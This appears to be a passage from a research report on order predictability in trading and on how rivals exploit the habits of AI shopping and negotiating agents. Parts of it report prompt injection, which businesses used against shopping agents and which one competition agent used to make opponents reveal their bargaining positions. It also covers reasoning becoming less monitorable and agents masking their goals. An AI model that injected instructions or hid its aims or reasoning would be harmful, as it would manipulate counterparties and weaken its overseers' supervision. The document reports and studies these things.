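where σᵥ is the uncertainty about the share's value and σᵤ is the standard deviation of noise trading. Suppose half the variance of noise trading comes from index funds, and they start announcing their orders. The market maker knows that these orders contain no news and no longer moves the price in response to them. The variance of the remaining noise trading is half what it was, so σᵤ falls by a factor of √2 and λ rises by 41%.

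The noise traders who don't announce therefore lose 41% more than before. The informed trader earns 29% less, because there is less noise trading to hide its orders in. Some of the funds' gain comes at the expense of other uninformed investors, though those investors may also benefit if the announcement attracts more counterparties to the market.

The model leaves out anyone who might trade ahead of the announced order. Trading ahead is the main danger in Brunnermeier and Pedersen's theory of predatory trading.

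### An oil fund that published its dates

Economists could compare the two theories by studying the United States Oil Fund (USO). The fund tracked the price of oil by holding futures contracts, which expire every month. Before each expiry it had to sell its contracts and buy ones that expired later, an operation known as a roll. It published its roll dates on its website, and anyone could estimate the size of the trades from its assets. *The Wall Street Journal* quoted a trader who said that profiting from the fund was "like taking candy from a baby".

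*Liquidity, Resiliency and Market Quality Around Predictable Trades* (Bessembinder, Carrion and colleagues, 2015) compares roll days with days shortly before, for twelve rolls between March 2008 and February 2009. By the last roll, the fund was selling about 85,000 contracts in a day, 16% of the trading in the expiring contract.

| | Other days | Roll days |
|---|---|---|
| Spread, expiring contract (basis points) | 1.17 | 1.13 |
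| Spread, next contract (basis points) | 1.51 | 1.40 |
| Contracts bid for near the best price, expiring contract | 48 | 53 |
| Accounts supplying liquidity, expiring contract | 9,698 | 10,470 |
| Accounts supplying liquidity, next contract | 860 | 1,416 |

Liquidity improved on every measure, even though the fund demanded so much of it. Bessembinder and colleagues also had regulatory records that identified each account. They looked at accounts that ended the week around a roll with little net change in their position and sorted them by when they bought and sold. It became significantly more common to sell the expiring contract before the roll, then buy it on the day of the fund's sales and afterwards. They found no increase in accounts selling alongside the fund on the day it sold.

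These accounts traded ahead of the fund, as Brunnermeier and Pedersen would expect, but then took the other side of its order. Whether the fund gained or lost depends on how long their early sales affected the price.

### When an anticipator helps

Bessembinder and colleagues work this out with a simple model. An investor has to sell 20 units of an asset worth $100 each. Each unit sold lowers the price by five cents, at least for a while, so the investor gets $99.00 a unit if nobody else reacts. Others who know about the sale can trade before, during and after it, as long as their purchases and sales cancel out. The model's equations give the following prices for two extreme cases in which the sale contains no news.

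| Price the investor gets | Nobody anticipates | One anticipator | Many competing anticipators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price recovers fully before the next period | $99.00 | $99.33 | $99.67 |
| Price never recovers | $99.00 | $98.67 | $99.00 |

If the price recovers, a single anticipator sells 3.33 units beforehand, buys 6.67 from the investor and sells the remaining 3.33 later. The early sales don't hurt the investor because their effect has worn off by the time the investor trades, and the investor's order now lowers the price only as much as a sale of 13.33 units would. With many anticipators, competition spreads the selling evenly over the three periods, and the investor does even better.

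If the price never recovers, the single anticipator sells 13.33 units before the investor's sale and buys them back during and after it. The investor has to sell at a price the anticipator has already pushed down. When anticipators compete with each other, they no longer harm the investor, but they don't help either.

Between these extremes, one anticipator helps the investor if less than about 76% of the price effect carries over from one period to the next. Bessembinder and colleagues estimated that only 1.4% of the temporary effect was left after a minute in the expiring oil contract. In the next contract, 69% was left after a minute and 33% after three. By this reasoning, a trader who sold a few seconds before the fund might harm it, but one who sold several minutes before would not.

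The fund announced the day it would trade, but rivals couldn't easily time their own trades to the exact moment. This was because the fund's contracts guaranteed it the day's official closing price and let the counterparties do the trading whenever they liked.

The rolls were still expensive. From 2006 to 2013 the fund paid about 25 basis points per roll, which came to 3% a year because it replaced its whole portfolio every month. The researchers consider this moderate for such large trades. But the gap between the two contracts' prices had already widened by 18 basis points before the fund's usual roll date, and it closed only in the last five days before expiry. Effects that disappear within minutes can't explain price pressure that lasts for days, so the model is less reassuring about traders who take positions a week ahead. The study also had no similar fund with secret roll dates for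 comparison, so it couldn't show whether the announcement saved money.

### Index funds that hide their trades

Li's *Should Passive Investors Actively Manage Their Trades?* makes that comparison for exchange-traded funds (ETFs), which investors can buy and sell like shares. The study covers 732 US funds that track share indexes. When an index adds or drops a company, the funds following it have to trade.

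More than half the funds follow public indexes, whose publishers announce changes at least five days ahead. These funds buy the new shares in a single day at the closing price. In the five days before they bought, the price moved against them by 67 basis points on average, and 20 basis points of that move reversed within the next 20 days.

Another 265 funds follow private indexes, often designed by the funds' own managers, whose changes aren't announced in advance. These funds also trade in one day at the close. For the same share, the price moved 14 basis points less before they traded, and the later reversal was smaller by 19 basis points after 20 days and 30 after 60 days. Li's main estimate of the saving, 30 basis points a trade, uses the 60-day period.

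A third group of funds, run by Vanguard, follows public indexes but hides the timing of its trades by reporting its holdings only once a month. Li matched 16 of these funds with funds that tracked the same index but reported daily. The two funds in each pair earned almost identical returns except around the quarterly index changes, when the Vanguard funds earned an average of 1.8 basis points more. Over a year that came to 7.3 basis points, or about 34 basis points for each trade. In return, investors accepted that their funds would sometimes deviate slightly from the index.

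The matched pairs are a strong comparison because both funds in each pair had the same shares to buy. But the Vanguard funds also spread their trades over about ten days. Splitting a large purchase makes it cheaper even if everyone knows about it, so Li's data can't show how much of the saving came from secrecy.

The funds with private indexes avoid that problem, since they trade in one day like the public ones, but they differ in other ways. They were smaller, holding $0.4 billion each on average, compared with $5.4 billion for the funds in the public group. Fewer other investors also traded alongside them. ETFs accounted for only about a tenth of the extra trading in a share on the day it joined a public index, and much of the rest probably came from other investors following the same index or trading ahead of it. A fund that buys when many others are buying pays for their price impact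 as well as its own, so following a private index might save money even if the fund announced every trade.

Gordon reports in *ETF industry hits back at claim index rebalances kill returns* that fund managers accused Li of overlooking the ways they keep trading costs down. But daily holdings show that the public-index funds almost always completed a change in one day, and their returns are consistent with trading at the close. Morningstar's *The Hidden Costs of Passive Investing* describes another analysis, which puts the extra cost of waiting for the close much higher, at up to hundreds of basis points.

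### When disclosure pays

The oil study and Li's study disagree less than their conclusions suggest. In both, prices moved against a fund that traded on a known date. Bessembinder and colleagues found that the oil market handled the order well. Li addressed a different question, whether the fund could have paid less, and found that it probably could.

The markets were different too. The oil fund traded in one of the world's busiest futures markets, and its rivals couldn't tell exactly when it would trade. Index funds buy many individual shares, some of them thinly traded, in a closing auction held at a time everyone knows. Xu and Cheng suggest that results in this field also conflict because some markets recover faster than others. They expect more round-trippers, the anticipators who sell back to the investor, in markets that recover quickly, such as oil futures.

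Disclosure is most likely to benefit an investor with no private information. If an order reflects private information, its effect on the price is permanent, and the anticipators' early trades do lasting damage. In the oil study's model, a single anticipator always hurts the investor when a trade's permanent effect on the price is more than 2.7 times its temporary effect, unless the temporary effect vanishes at once.

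Others also have to believe the announcement, because an investor with bad news about a company has a reason to pose as an index fund. If buyers think there is a one-in-three chance that the seller in the earlier table knows the asset is worth $2 less, they will offer 67 cents less, which wipes out the gain from $99.00 to $99.67. USO and the index funds are easy to believe because their published rules determine what they trade. It would be much harder to believe a hedge fund that said it had no private information.

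Finally, enough rivals must compete to take the other side. Index funds seem to meet the first two conditions but not this one. Li tested a portfolio that bought shares four days before the index funds did and sold them at the close on the day the funds bought, and that made the reverse trades in shares the funds were dropping. It earned 3.45% a year after adjustment for common risks. With enough competition, that profit should have disappeared, and the funds would have paid less.

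Regulation limits what a fund can keep secret. According to Li, the SEC required funds with private indexes to publish their holdings every day. These funds could hide a change until they started trading, but if they spread the trades over several days, the holdings published after the first day would reveal it to everyone.

### What hidden orders cost everyone else

Investors who hide their orders still rely on prices set by people who don't. In August 2026, about a quarter of off-exchange volume traded at the midpoint between the displayed bid and ask, according to Rosenblatt. There would be no midpoint if nobody displayed orders. Each investor gains by hiding, but displayed prices contain less information as more investors hide.

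Secrecy can also make a market more fragile. Cespa and Vives (2025), in *Market opacity and fragility*, model a market in which some potential counterparties can't see the order flow well and so supply less liquidity. The shortage can lead others to demand more liquidity, which can turn a small shortage into something like a flash crash. In their model, making order flow more transparent raises total welfare.

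Anticipators also do some good here. In Xu and Cheng's model, an HFT that trades ahead of an informed investor brings the investor's information into the price sooner. Slower, uninformed traders lose less because the price has already moved part of the way when they trade. The final price is no more accurate, since the HFT has discovered nothing new. An investor who hides from the HFT keeps more of the profit and leaves the slower traders with out-of-date prices for longer.

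But exchanges shouldn't necessarily force investors to show everything. Prices reflect news only because somebody found it, and an investor who expects rivals to take most of the profit has less reason to look. Dark pools may even make prices more informative in some cases. Informed investors tend to be on the same side at the same time, so many of them won't find a match in the pool and will trade on an exchange instead.

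### Secrecy from rivals and from supervisors

A regulator can see orders that are hidden from rivals. The researchers who studied the oil fund could follow individual accounts because the futures regulator kept records that the fund's rivals never saw. The Canadian study of large orders and Clark-Joseph's study of small test orders also relied on such records.

The United States has built a much larger system of this kind for shares and options, the consolidated audit trail. In 2012, the SEC ordered the exchanges to create it, two years after a flash crash that took officials months to reconstruct. Exchanges and brokers report every order, change, cancellation and trade, and brokers' reports are due by the following morning. Each customer has a code, so regulators can connect child orders that an investor sent through different brokers. A scheme like Yuen and colleagues' could hide an investor's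 net position from every broker, but the SEC could still see it unless the investor also hid who owned the accounts.

Anyone who broke into such a database could learn what every large investor was doing. Concerns about privacy and cost have led to challenges. In February 2025 the SEC stopped requiring brokers to report the names, addresses and birth years of most individual customers. In July 2025 a federal appeals court struck down the SEC's order on how to share the system's costs. Neither decision ended the reporting of orders. Regulators can still use the codes to link a customer's trades, and can ask the broker for the name when they need it.

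## Whether AI agents are exploited for being predictable

A program that splits an order into slices follows fairly narrow rules, so rivals can learn them. AI agents that shop or bargain for someone are more flexible, and most now run on language models, which are programs trained on large amounts of text to produce more of it. Rivalry could make these agents harder to predict only if rivals profit from the agents' habits and the agents or their builders respond by making those habits harder to learn. There is a fair amount of evidence that rivals could profit, but very little that agents or their builders have responded this way.

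### Go programs beaten by a trained opponent

The clearest case of an AI system losing because of fixed habits comes from the board game Go. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained a program to beat the Go program KataGo. Their program practised against a fixed copy of KataGo and learned whatever made it lose. It won more than 97% of games against KataGo at superhuman settings.

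The attacker didn't play Go well, but it led KataGo into serious blunders. In the most famous one, KataGo built a ring of stones and overlooked that the ring was about to be captured. The attack also worked on other superhuman Go programs that the attacker had never practised against, and human experts learned to carry it out without a computer's help.

KataGo's developer responded by adding positions from such games to the program's training. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) reports that an attacker, after some further training, won 65% of games against the December 2023 version. The developer then added positions from the newer attacks, but another retrained attacker won 56% against the May 2024 version, even when KataGo searched very deeply before each move. Both rates are well below 97%, so the defence probably helped. But KataGo had only learned to handle particular attacks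 better, and each new version was again a fixed program that an attacker could train against.

Anyone can download KataGo, so the attackers could play as many practice games as they liked. A company that bargains with a rival's agent usually gets only a few encounters and can't see the agent's instructions. It's less clear whether the company can still learn enough to profit.

### Habits of shopping agents

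Microsoft researchers looked for such habits in a simulated market, *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025). In the larger version, 100 customers' agents searched for restaurants or contractors among 300 businesses, each with its own agent. A customer might want a particular dish and outdoor seating at the lowest price. The customer's agent had to search, ask questions, compare offers and pay.

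Every model tested favoured the first offer to arrive. Agents accepted the first of three offers between 60% and 100% of the time, and rarely took the third. GPT-4.1 was the least biased when hiring contractors, but it still chose the first offer 60% of the time and the third 13.3%. The strongest models showed no such preference for businesses at the top of the search results, so their bias came from the order in which offers arrived.

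Suppose a contractor makes a hypothetical $10 on each job. At GPT-4.1's selection rates, answering first is worth an average of $6.00 per customer and answering third $1.33. The contractor could therefore spend up to $4.67 per customer on faster replies, which do nothing for the customer. It could also send a worse offer quickly and hope that the agent doesn't wait for a better one.

Bansal and colleagues think this bias helps explain why more choice made customers worse off. When agents received 100 search results instead of three, the customers' total gain fell by 65% with Claude Sonnet 4, though by only 4% with GPT-4o. But no business exploited the bias. The market was static, and neither side learned from earlier sales. The test of the bias also counted which offers won and did not measure what customers lost by accepting them.

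Some businesses in the experiment tried to manipulate the customers' agents with invented awards, fake reviews, or prompt injection, which is text that a model will mistake for an instruction. GPT-4o and two small open models often sent all their payments to businesses that used prompt injection, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 was barely affected by any of these tricks. Susceptibility to manipulation therefore varied a lot between models, but all of them preferred early offers.

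### Habits of negotiating agents

Agents that haggle over a price seem to have habits too. In *The Automated but Risky Game*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) had nine language models buy and sell products ranging from electronics to houses. The buyer had a budget, and only the seller knew the wholesale cost. As a seller, GPT-4.1 made 13.3 times the total profit of GPT-3.5, the weakest model. The choice of seller also mattered more than the choice of buyer. The average discount varied by up to 14.9 percentage points across sellers when GPT-3.5 was buying, but by only 2.6 points across buyers when GPT-3.5 was selling.

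Buyers with large budgets settled sooner, although they were told to get the lowest possible price. A seller who could guess a buyer's budget might exploit this by holding out longer. The large differences in profit don't show that sellers did so, because a stronger model may bargain better with every buyer.

*Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (2026) suggests that agents are often poor at using what they know about each other. The negotiating agents formed fairly accurate beliefs about the other side's priorities long before they reached a deal, partly from the conversation. Yet the final price had little to do with either side's priorities and mostly followed the first price that anyone proposed. A rival could exploit this habit by opening with an extreme offer.

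Negotiating agents also rarely walk away. They reached agreement in 98.9% of the 9,840 supply-chain negotiations in *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) and captured 95.4% of the possible joint gain, before counting the cost of delay. A rival who expects agreement almost every time has less reason to take a threat to leave seriously, even though agreeing is usually sensible when both sides can gain from it.

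The best evidence of deliberate exploitation comes from a competition run by MIT researchers and described in *Advancing AI Negotiations* (Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues, 2025). The 253 entrants wrote instructions for agents that all ran on GPT-4o-mini, with a setting that made its replies fairly repeatable. Each agent negotiated with every other agent over a tenancy, a job and the price of a chair, making about 120,000 negotiations in all.

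The agent that claimed the most value for itself used prompt injection, putting commands in its messages that got opposing agents to reveal their bargaining positions. Whenever an opponent then made a worse offer than it had revealed it would accept, the agent asked, "How am I supposed to do that?" Since all its opponents ran on one model, the same trick could work on many of them. But the competition also scored agents on the impression they left, and the other agents rated this one among the worst 4% to deal with, so it did not win overall.

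### Predicting a rival with the same model

Two companies may build their agents on the same public model. Each could then run that model to predict what the other's agent will do, without learning its behavior from scratch.

Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart came close to testing this in *Predicting Decisions of AI Agents from Limited Interaction through Text-Tabular Modeling* (2026). Student teams had built 91 agents, all using versions of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, for a contest with a $2,000 prize. The agents either split a sum of money or negotiated the price of an item. The researchers gave a predictor up to 16 of an agent's past games and used it to predict whether the agent would accept an offer in a new game.

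In one test, Gemini 2.5 Flash itself made the predictions. The researchers measured how often it rated an offer the agent accepted as more acceptable than one the agent refused, so guessing would score 50%. After 16 games, Gemini scored about 77% in money-splitting games and 79% in price negotiations. It was much worse at predicting the agents' own offers. In money-splitting games, its forecasts were typically less accurate than always guessing the agent's average offer.

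A statistical model trained on the decisions of 13 other agents, each running on a different language model, did better. It also used the internal activity of a small language model that read the conversation. After the same 16 games, its best version scored 83% for splitting money and 85% for negotiating a price. It scored 67% and 81% for agents it had no data on, so a newcomer was partly predictable from how other AI agents behave.

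A shared model may still be useful for prediction despite Gemini's weaker results. The students had added hidden instructions and rules of their own, so asking Gemini what an agent would do differed from running a copy of the agent. These additions gave the agents some opacity of the rule, because outsiders knew the base model but not what the students had built around it. A rival who obtained the full instructions could run a much closer copy. The study measured only how accurate the predictions were, not what anyone could earn from them.

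Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inference-Time Computation via Opponent Simulation*, did measure earnings. In their main bargaining game, a seller whose item costs 43 to make bargains repeatedly with a buyer who can pay up to 63. Before each move, the agent generates five possible messages. A second model uses the earlier games to imitate the opponent, so the agent can simulate the outcome of each message and send the one with the best result.

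This method beat every alternative the researchers tried in their main tests against Gemini opponents. The gain depended heavily on which model used it. As sellers, a Qwen model gained more than six times as much as a Claude model, whose gain was only slightly larger than its margin of error. Simply giving a model more time to think sometimes made it do worse.

Liu and colleagues avoided having a model simulate an exact copy of itself. When both sides ran on Gemini 2.5 Flash, the agent simulated its opponent with the smaller Flash-Lite, to prevent what they call self-modelling bias. The experiment is therefore good evidence that simulating an opponent helps, but it doesn't show how much more an identical model would help.

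An agent that predicts its opponent well doesn't always gain at the opponent's expense. In a second game, the two sides traded resources they valued differently, and their combined gain was largest when both used the simulation method.

The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee (2025) warned in *Financial Stability in Focus* of a more harmful version, in which AI models might find and exploit weaknesses in other firms' trading strategies in a way that sets off or amplifies price movements. It described this as a future risk, not as something it had observed.

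### Language models and random choice

If rivals do begin to exploit an agent's habits, the agent could respond by randomising. Foster (2026), in *Do Language Models Mix?*, tested whether six recent language models can do this, using a game in which one player wants to match the other's choice and the other wants to avoid a match. In one version, the prizes are:

| | Column plays Left | Column plays Right |
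|---|---|---|
| Row plays Top | Row $80, Column $10 | Row $10, Column $20 |
| Row plays Bottom | Row $10, Column $20 | Row $20, Column $10 |

The $80 prize tempts Row to play Top. But if Row plays Top more than half the time, Column can gain by always playing Right. Row should therefore choose Top exactly half the time, however large the prize is. Column has to make Top and Bottom equally attractive to Row. If Column plays Left with probability q, that requires

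80q + 10(1 − q) = 10q + 20(1 − q)

which gives q = 1/8.

When the models could reason but had no random-number tool, they played Top between 95% and 99.7% of the time in games with this ratio of prizes. If Column knew this and always played Right, it would earn nearly $20 a game instead of its equilibrium $15, and Row would earn little more than $10 instead of $18.75.

People make the same mistake. In the earlier experiment by Goeree and Holt that Foster builds on, 96% of players chose Top. But a rival who learns one person's habits has to start again with the next person, whereas experience with one AI agent may carry over to every other agent that runs on the same model in a similar way.

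In nearly all the replies that Foster read from three of the models, the model worked out the correct probabilities but then gave a reason to pick one option anyway. One wrote that it should in effect be flipping a coin, continued, "But since I have to pick one", and chose Top.

They also failed when Foster told them which probabilities to use. When asked to choose one letter a quarter of the time and another three-quarters, most models picked the second letter every time. *Failure to Mix* (2025) had found that earlier models had similar trouble following stated probabilities.

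Showing the models their own past choices brought their totals closer to the instructed proportions but left the order easy to guess. When told to choose each letter half the time, five of the six models switched letters in 80 to 99% of consecutive decisions, so a rival who always bet on a switch would usually be right. All 48 of Gemma 4's ten-choice sequences contained exactly five of each letter, whereas fair coin tosses would produce that split in only about 12 of 48.

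A tool that returned a random number between 0 and 1 largely solved this problem. It helped less in the game, where the models had to decide for themselves whether to use it and with what probabilities.

| Model | Average error without the tool, given stated probabilities (percentage points) | Average error with the tool | Could an opponent profit in the game despite the tool? |
|---|---|---|---|
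| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 16.8 | 2.1 | No clear gain |
| GPT-6 Luna | 18.7 | 2.7 | No clear gain |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 15.5 | 3.0 | Yes |
| Gemma 4 | 17.6 | 0.9 | Yes |
| Qwen3.8 | 18.4 | 1.4 | Yes |
| Nemotron 3.5 | 18.7 | 1.0 | Yes |

An opponent could earn about 4 to 14% more than in equilibrium against the four models that remained exploitable, on average over both roles and all the prizes. Gemma 4 used the tool in only 7% of decisions when Row's top prize was large. Nemotron used it almost every time but often with the wrong probabilities.

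These gains are estimates, because no opponent actually learned to beat the models. Foster used half of each model's replies to find the opponent's best move and the other half to measure what that move would earn. The instructions also described a single game against a stranger, with no hint that anyone was studying the model's past choices. An agent that knew it was being watched might use the tool more often.

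A model without such a tool could try to supply its own randomness. *String Seed of Thought* (2025) proposes prompting a model to write a random-looking string of characters and then use it to choose a move. But the string comes from the model, so it may have patterns of its own.

*Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity* (2025) finds that models are better at being random before the ordinary training that turns them into useful assistants than after it. Today's agents may therefore be predictable partly as a side effect of being trained to follow instructions reliably.

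### Inferring an agent's goals, and masking them

An agent doesn't hide its goals by randomising a choice. Inverse reinforcement learning is the problem of working out an agent's goals from its behaviour. It is called inverse because an observer infers the rewards from the actions, whereas in ordinary reinforcement learning a program receives rewards and learns which actions earn them.

Suppose a buying agent can get a part for $100 in ten days or for $110 in five days, and chooses the faster delivery. The supplier learns that five days are worth at least $10 to the buyer. Next time, the supplier asks an extra $20 for the faster delivery and the agent refuses, so five days are worth less than $20. A few more offers would narrow this down further, and the supplier could then charge almost the full amount. (The numbers are invented.)

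Rucker, Adams and colleagues (2021), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Strategy Identification*, used this approach on data from a combat game and told three preset strategies apart by the rewards they seemed to pursue. The strategies were not designed to avoid identification.

An agent can hide its goals by sometimes choosing something other than what it wants. If five days are worth $15 to the buyer, refusing to pay $10 for them costs it $5. If the refusal persuades the supplier to charge $8 instead of $14 from then on, the buyer saves $6 on its next order, which more than covers the $5. But if it never buys from that supplier again, it doesn't recover the loss.

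Krishnamurthy and co-authors work out such a defence in *Inverse-Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022). In their example, an adversary probes a radar to see how it responds. The radar deliberately chooses responses that are worse than its best one and exceed its own resource limits, so that the adversary's reconstruction of its strategy is badly wrong. The researchers also put an upper limit on the probability that the masking fails when the radar knows only roughly how the adversary is probing it.

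Their main result doesn't cover an adversary who knows about the masking, a case they suggest for future work. A supplier who suspected that the buyer's refusal was a bluff would give it less weight. *Non-Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) models such a contest between two players with directly opposed aims. Only one of them knows the true objective, and the other has to infer it while expecting the first to hide it. The problem resembles Yang and Zhu's, where the investor adds noise to her orders and the back-runners allow for it.

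Hiding an aim once is easier than hiding it repeatedly. *Deceptive Reinforcement Learning for Privacy-Preserving Planning* (2021) notes that observers usually infer goals from many examples of behaviour, while its method is designed to mislead them during a single one. A company's agent that deals with the same suppliers every week would have to hide its aims for much longer.

### Whether rivals have made agents harder to read

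None of these studies observed AI agents becoming less predictable because rivals were exploiting them. Most couldn't have, because they tested agents that stayed the same throughout.

The experiment by Liu and colleagues is a partial exception, and its results point the other way. The opponents in the main tests kept a full record of earlier games and could change their behaviour in response, but the model that simulated them still became more accurate over successive games. The researchers also had pairs of ordinary Gemini agents bargain 20 times, and in most pairings earnings hardly changed between the first five games and the last five. Agents like these don't seem to learn much about their rivals unless someone designs them to, so it's not surprising that they don't learn to evade them either.

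Designers have begun to plan for rivals. In the MIT competition, the agent with the best combined results reasoned carefully before each negotiation, and its designer had given it safeguards to conceal that reasoning from its counterparts. It came in the top 7% for the value it claimed and the top 3% for the impression it left. Vaccaro and colleagues didn't test the agent without its safeguards, so its success may have come mainly from its preparation.

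In *Code-Space Response Oracles* (2026), a language model writes programs that play games against other programs. One of the model's programs chooses at random between equally likely predictions of its opponent's next move, with a comment in the code that this is "to make our agent less predictable". So a language model can come up with the idea of randomising against a rival, but this one example doesn't show how common that is or whether it helped.

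An AI system can also become harder to understand for reasons unrelated to rivals. OpenAI's "Safety overview: GPT-6 Astra" (September 2026) reported that the model's reasoning had become less monitorable, meaning that people who read it are less able to tell what the model is doing. That makes the model harder to supervise, but it is not evidence that competition made the model opaque. A rival usually can't read that reasoning, and may still be able to predict the model's behavior from its past actions.

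### What holds opacity back

Shared base models make exploitation more rewarding, because a rival can use what it learns from one agent against many others. A company that rents such a model can write its own instructions but can't easily remove a habit the model acquired in training. The developer could remove the habit for everybody at once, but it may have little reason to if customers mainly want consistent answers.

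Principals also have to understand their own agents. Some of the buying agents that Zhu and colleagues tested went over their budgets or paid more than the retail price. A company whose agent does this needs to know whether the agent made a mistake or was masking its aims. The two are hard to tell apart because masking consists of making bad choices on purpose. A company that can't check the reason for a loss will probably prefer an agent that never takes one on purpose, even if suppliers can work out that agent's aims more easily.

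Randomisation is easier to supervise. Foster recommends giving the agent the right probabilities and the random-number tool where those probabilities are known, and checking how often the agent makes each choice before putting it to use. If an agent should play Left one time in eight, its observed share over 480 decisions would typically differ from that by about 1.5 percentage points through chance alone, so a much larger gap would suggest a fault. An auditor could also compare each random number with the choice that followed. These audits would expose a secret rule but wouldn't help a rival guess the next draw.

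Public authorities have less freedom to be unpredictable. Danielsson, Macrae and Uthemann (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and Systemic Risk*, argue that banks could game an AI supervisor because it would respond to them consistently. Human supervisors are harder to game partly because they are less consistent. An AI supervisor could respond at random, but people expect the authorities to apply the same rules to everyone and to explain their decisions. Some randomness is still acceptable. Tax authorities already audit some people at random, which deters evasion without making the tax rules less clear. Banks might similarly accept random inspections, though they would be unlikely to accept random penalties.

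## When being readable makes cooperation possible

When a trading firm anticipates an investor's order, most of its gain comes at someone else's expense, so the investor wants to be hard to predict. In other dealings, both sides lose if neither can predict what the other will do. A lender who can't tell whether a borrower will repay won't lend, so even an honest borrower goes without a loan. Game theorists have asked whether AI agents could avoid such losses by letting others read their code or run copies of them.

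### Programs that read each other

The standard example is the prisoner's dilemma. Two players each choose once whether to cooperate or defect, without seeing the other's choice. Each gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets nothing. Each player gets more by defecting, whatever the other does, so two rational players both defect and get 1 point each, when they could have had 3 each by cooperating.

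In 2004 the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz studied a version in which each player submits a program that can read the other program's code before choosing. Suppose both players submit a program that cooperates if the other's code is identical to its own and defects otherwise. Both get 3. A player who switches to any other program will face defection and get at most 1, so neither wants to switch. Tennenholtz called such a pair of programs a program equilibrium. *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (2022) traces the same program back to a 1984 paper by McAfee.

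Exact matching is fragile. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) points out that adding a comment to one copy ends the cooperation, even though comments don't affect what a program does. Two companies that wrote their agents separately would not produce identical code.

### Cooperating without identical code

*Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014) constructs more robust programs, which cooperate when they can prove from the other program's code that it will cooperate with them. These programs don't need identical code to cooperate, and they never cooperate with a program that defects against them.

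When two of these programs meet, both cooperate, even though each seems to be waiting for the other. This follows from Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic. It implies that if the programs can prove the statement "if there is a proof that we both cooperate, then we both cooperate", they can also prove that they both cooperate. They can prove this statement because each program cooperates once it finds such a proof, so both find one and cooperate. According to *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026), this works even if the programs can search only for proofs up to a certain length, as long as the limit is high enough.

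A program could also run the other program to see what it does. If both do this, they never finish, because each simulated copy starts a simulation of its own. *Math for AI safety* (2026) describes a remedy in which each program skips the simulation a small fraction of the time. Suppose each program cooperates outright 5% of the time (an invented figure) and otherwise simulates the other and copies its choice. The chain of simulations then ends after about 20 steps on average, the last program cooperates, and all the others copy that choice. Against this strategy, a program that always defects gets 5 one time in twenty and 1 the rest of the time, for an average of 1.2, far below the 3 it would get by cooperating.

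These methods have had little success with ordinary code. *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (Glass, 2026) describes a 2013 tournament in which every program received its opponent's code. The top three programs ignored that code and played at random.

### Paying to inspect a robot

Kovařík, Hammond and colleagues (2024), in *Game Theory with Simulation in the Presence of Unpredictable Randomisation*, study a case where only one side can examine the other and has to pay for it. Bob asks Alice to lend him $100,000, which he can use to make a profit of $40,000. He sends a robot to act for him. If Alice trusts the robot, it can either share the profit equally or steal her money. In thousands of dollars, the outcomes are:

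| | Robot cooperates | Robot defects |
|---|---|---|
| Alice trusts | Alice 20, Bob 20 | Alice −100, Bob 100 |
| Alice walks out | Alice 0, Bob 0 | Alice 0, Bob 0 |

Without inspection, Bob would send a robot that steals. Alice knows this and walks out, so both get nothing.

Now suppose Alice can pay 2 to simulate the robot and learn exactly what it will do, including the result of any random draw. Bob still won't always send an honest robot. If he did, Alice could save the 2 by not inspecting, and Bob would then be tempted to steal. In equilibrium, both vary what they do. If Bob sends a robot that defects with probability d, Alice's average gain is

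trusting blindly: 20(1 − d) − 100d

inspecting first: 20(1 − d) − 2

The two are equal when d is 2%. Bob also has to be indifferent between sending an honest robot and a thieving one. An honest robot earns him 20 whether or not Alice inspects it. A thieving one earns him 100 if she doesn't inspect and nothing if she does, so she has to inspect 80% of the time to make his options equal. Alice then averages 17.6 and Bob 20. She gets robbed in one deal out of 250, but both do far better than if she had walked out.

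### When Alice learns only the probabilities

Bob's robot may use randomness that Alice can't predict. She can then inspect the robot to learn how likely it is to cooperate, but not what it will do this time.

Suppose Bob's robots always cooperate. He could replace them with robots that cooperate 99% of the time. Alice would still expect to gain 0.99 × 20 − 0.01 × 100 = 18.8 by trusting one, so she would trust it, and Bob's average would rise from 20 to 20.8. He has the same reason to go on to 98%, 97% and lower. If the robot cooperates with probability p, trusting it is worth

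20p − 100(1 − p) = 120p − 100

to Alice. To recover the 2 she spent on inspection, she needs p to be at least 102/120, or 85%. But Bob can go lower still. By the time Alice knows p, she has already spent the 2, so she will trust any robot that doesn't lose her money from then on. Bob therefore lowers p to 100/120, or 83.3%. Trusting the robot is now worth exactly zero to Alice, while Bob would average 33.3.

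Alice can work this out in advance. Inspecting would reduce her payoff by 2 and gain her nothing, so she doesn't inspect. If she trusted Bob blindly, he would send a robot that always steals, so she walks out, just as she would if inspection were impossible.

Bob has lost the deal because he was free to randomise. The trader in the early-or-late guessing game could safely publish the odds, but publishing Bob's odds would not be enough here, because Alice needs to know the actual draw. The random-number tool that made two of Foster's language models hard to exploit would hurt an agent in Bob's position, unless Alice could also see the number it drew.

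### Why a partial-trust option helps

Trust can survive if Alice has a better fallback than walking out. Kovařík and colleagues add a partial-trust option, such as registering the business somewhere with higher taxes but safer banks. Under partial trust, each side gets only 10 if the robot cooperates, and the robot can steal only 25 if it defects. The robot can't tell which level of trust Alice has chosen.

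Alice prefers full trust to partial trust when

20p − 100(1 − p) ≥ 10p − 25(1 − p)

which means p must be at least 75/85, or about 88.2% (the paper prints 88.3%). At that rate, Bob averages 29.4 from full trust. If he lowers it any further, an inspection will lead Alice to switch to partial trust, and he will average about 12. So Bob stops at 88.2%, where trusting the robot is worth 5.9 to Alice.

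In equilibrium, Alice still inspects only about 31% of the time and otherwise chooses partial trust without inspecting. Bob usually sends the 88.2% robot, but 8% of the time he sends one that always defects. That rate is 2/25 because inspecting lowers Alice's payoff by 2, while a robot that always defects lowers it by 25 if she hasn't inspected it.

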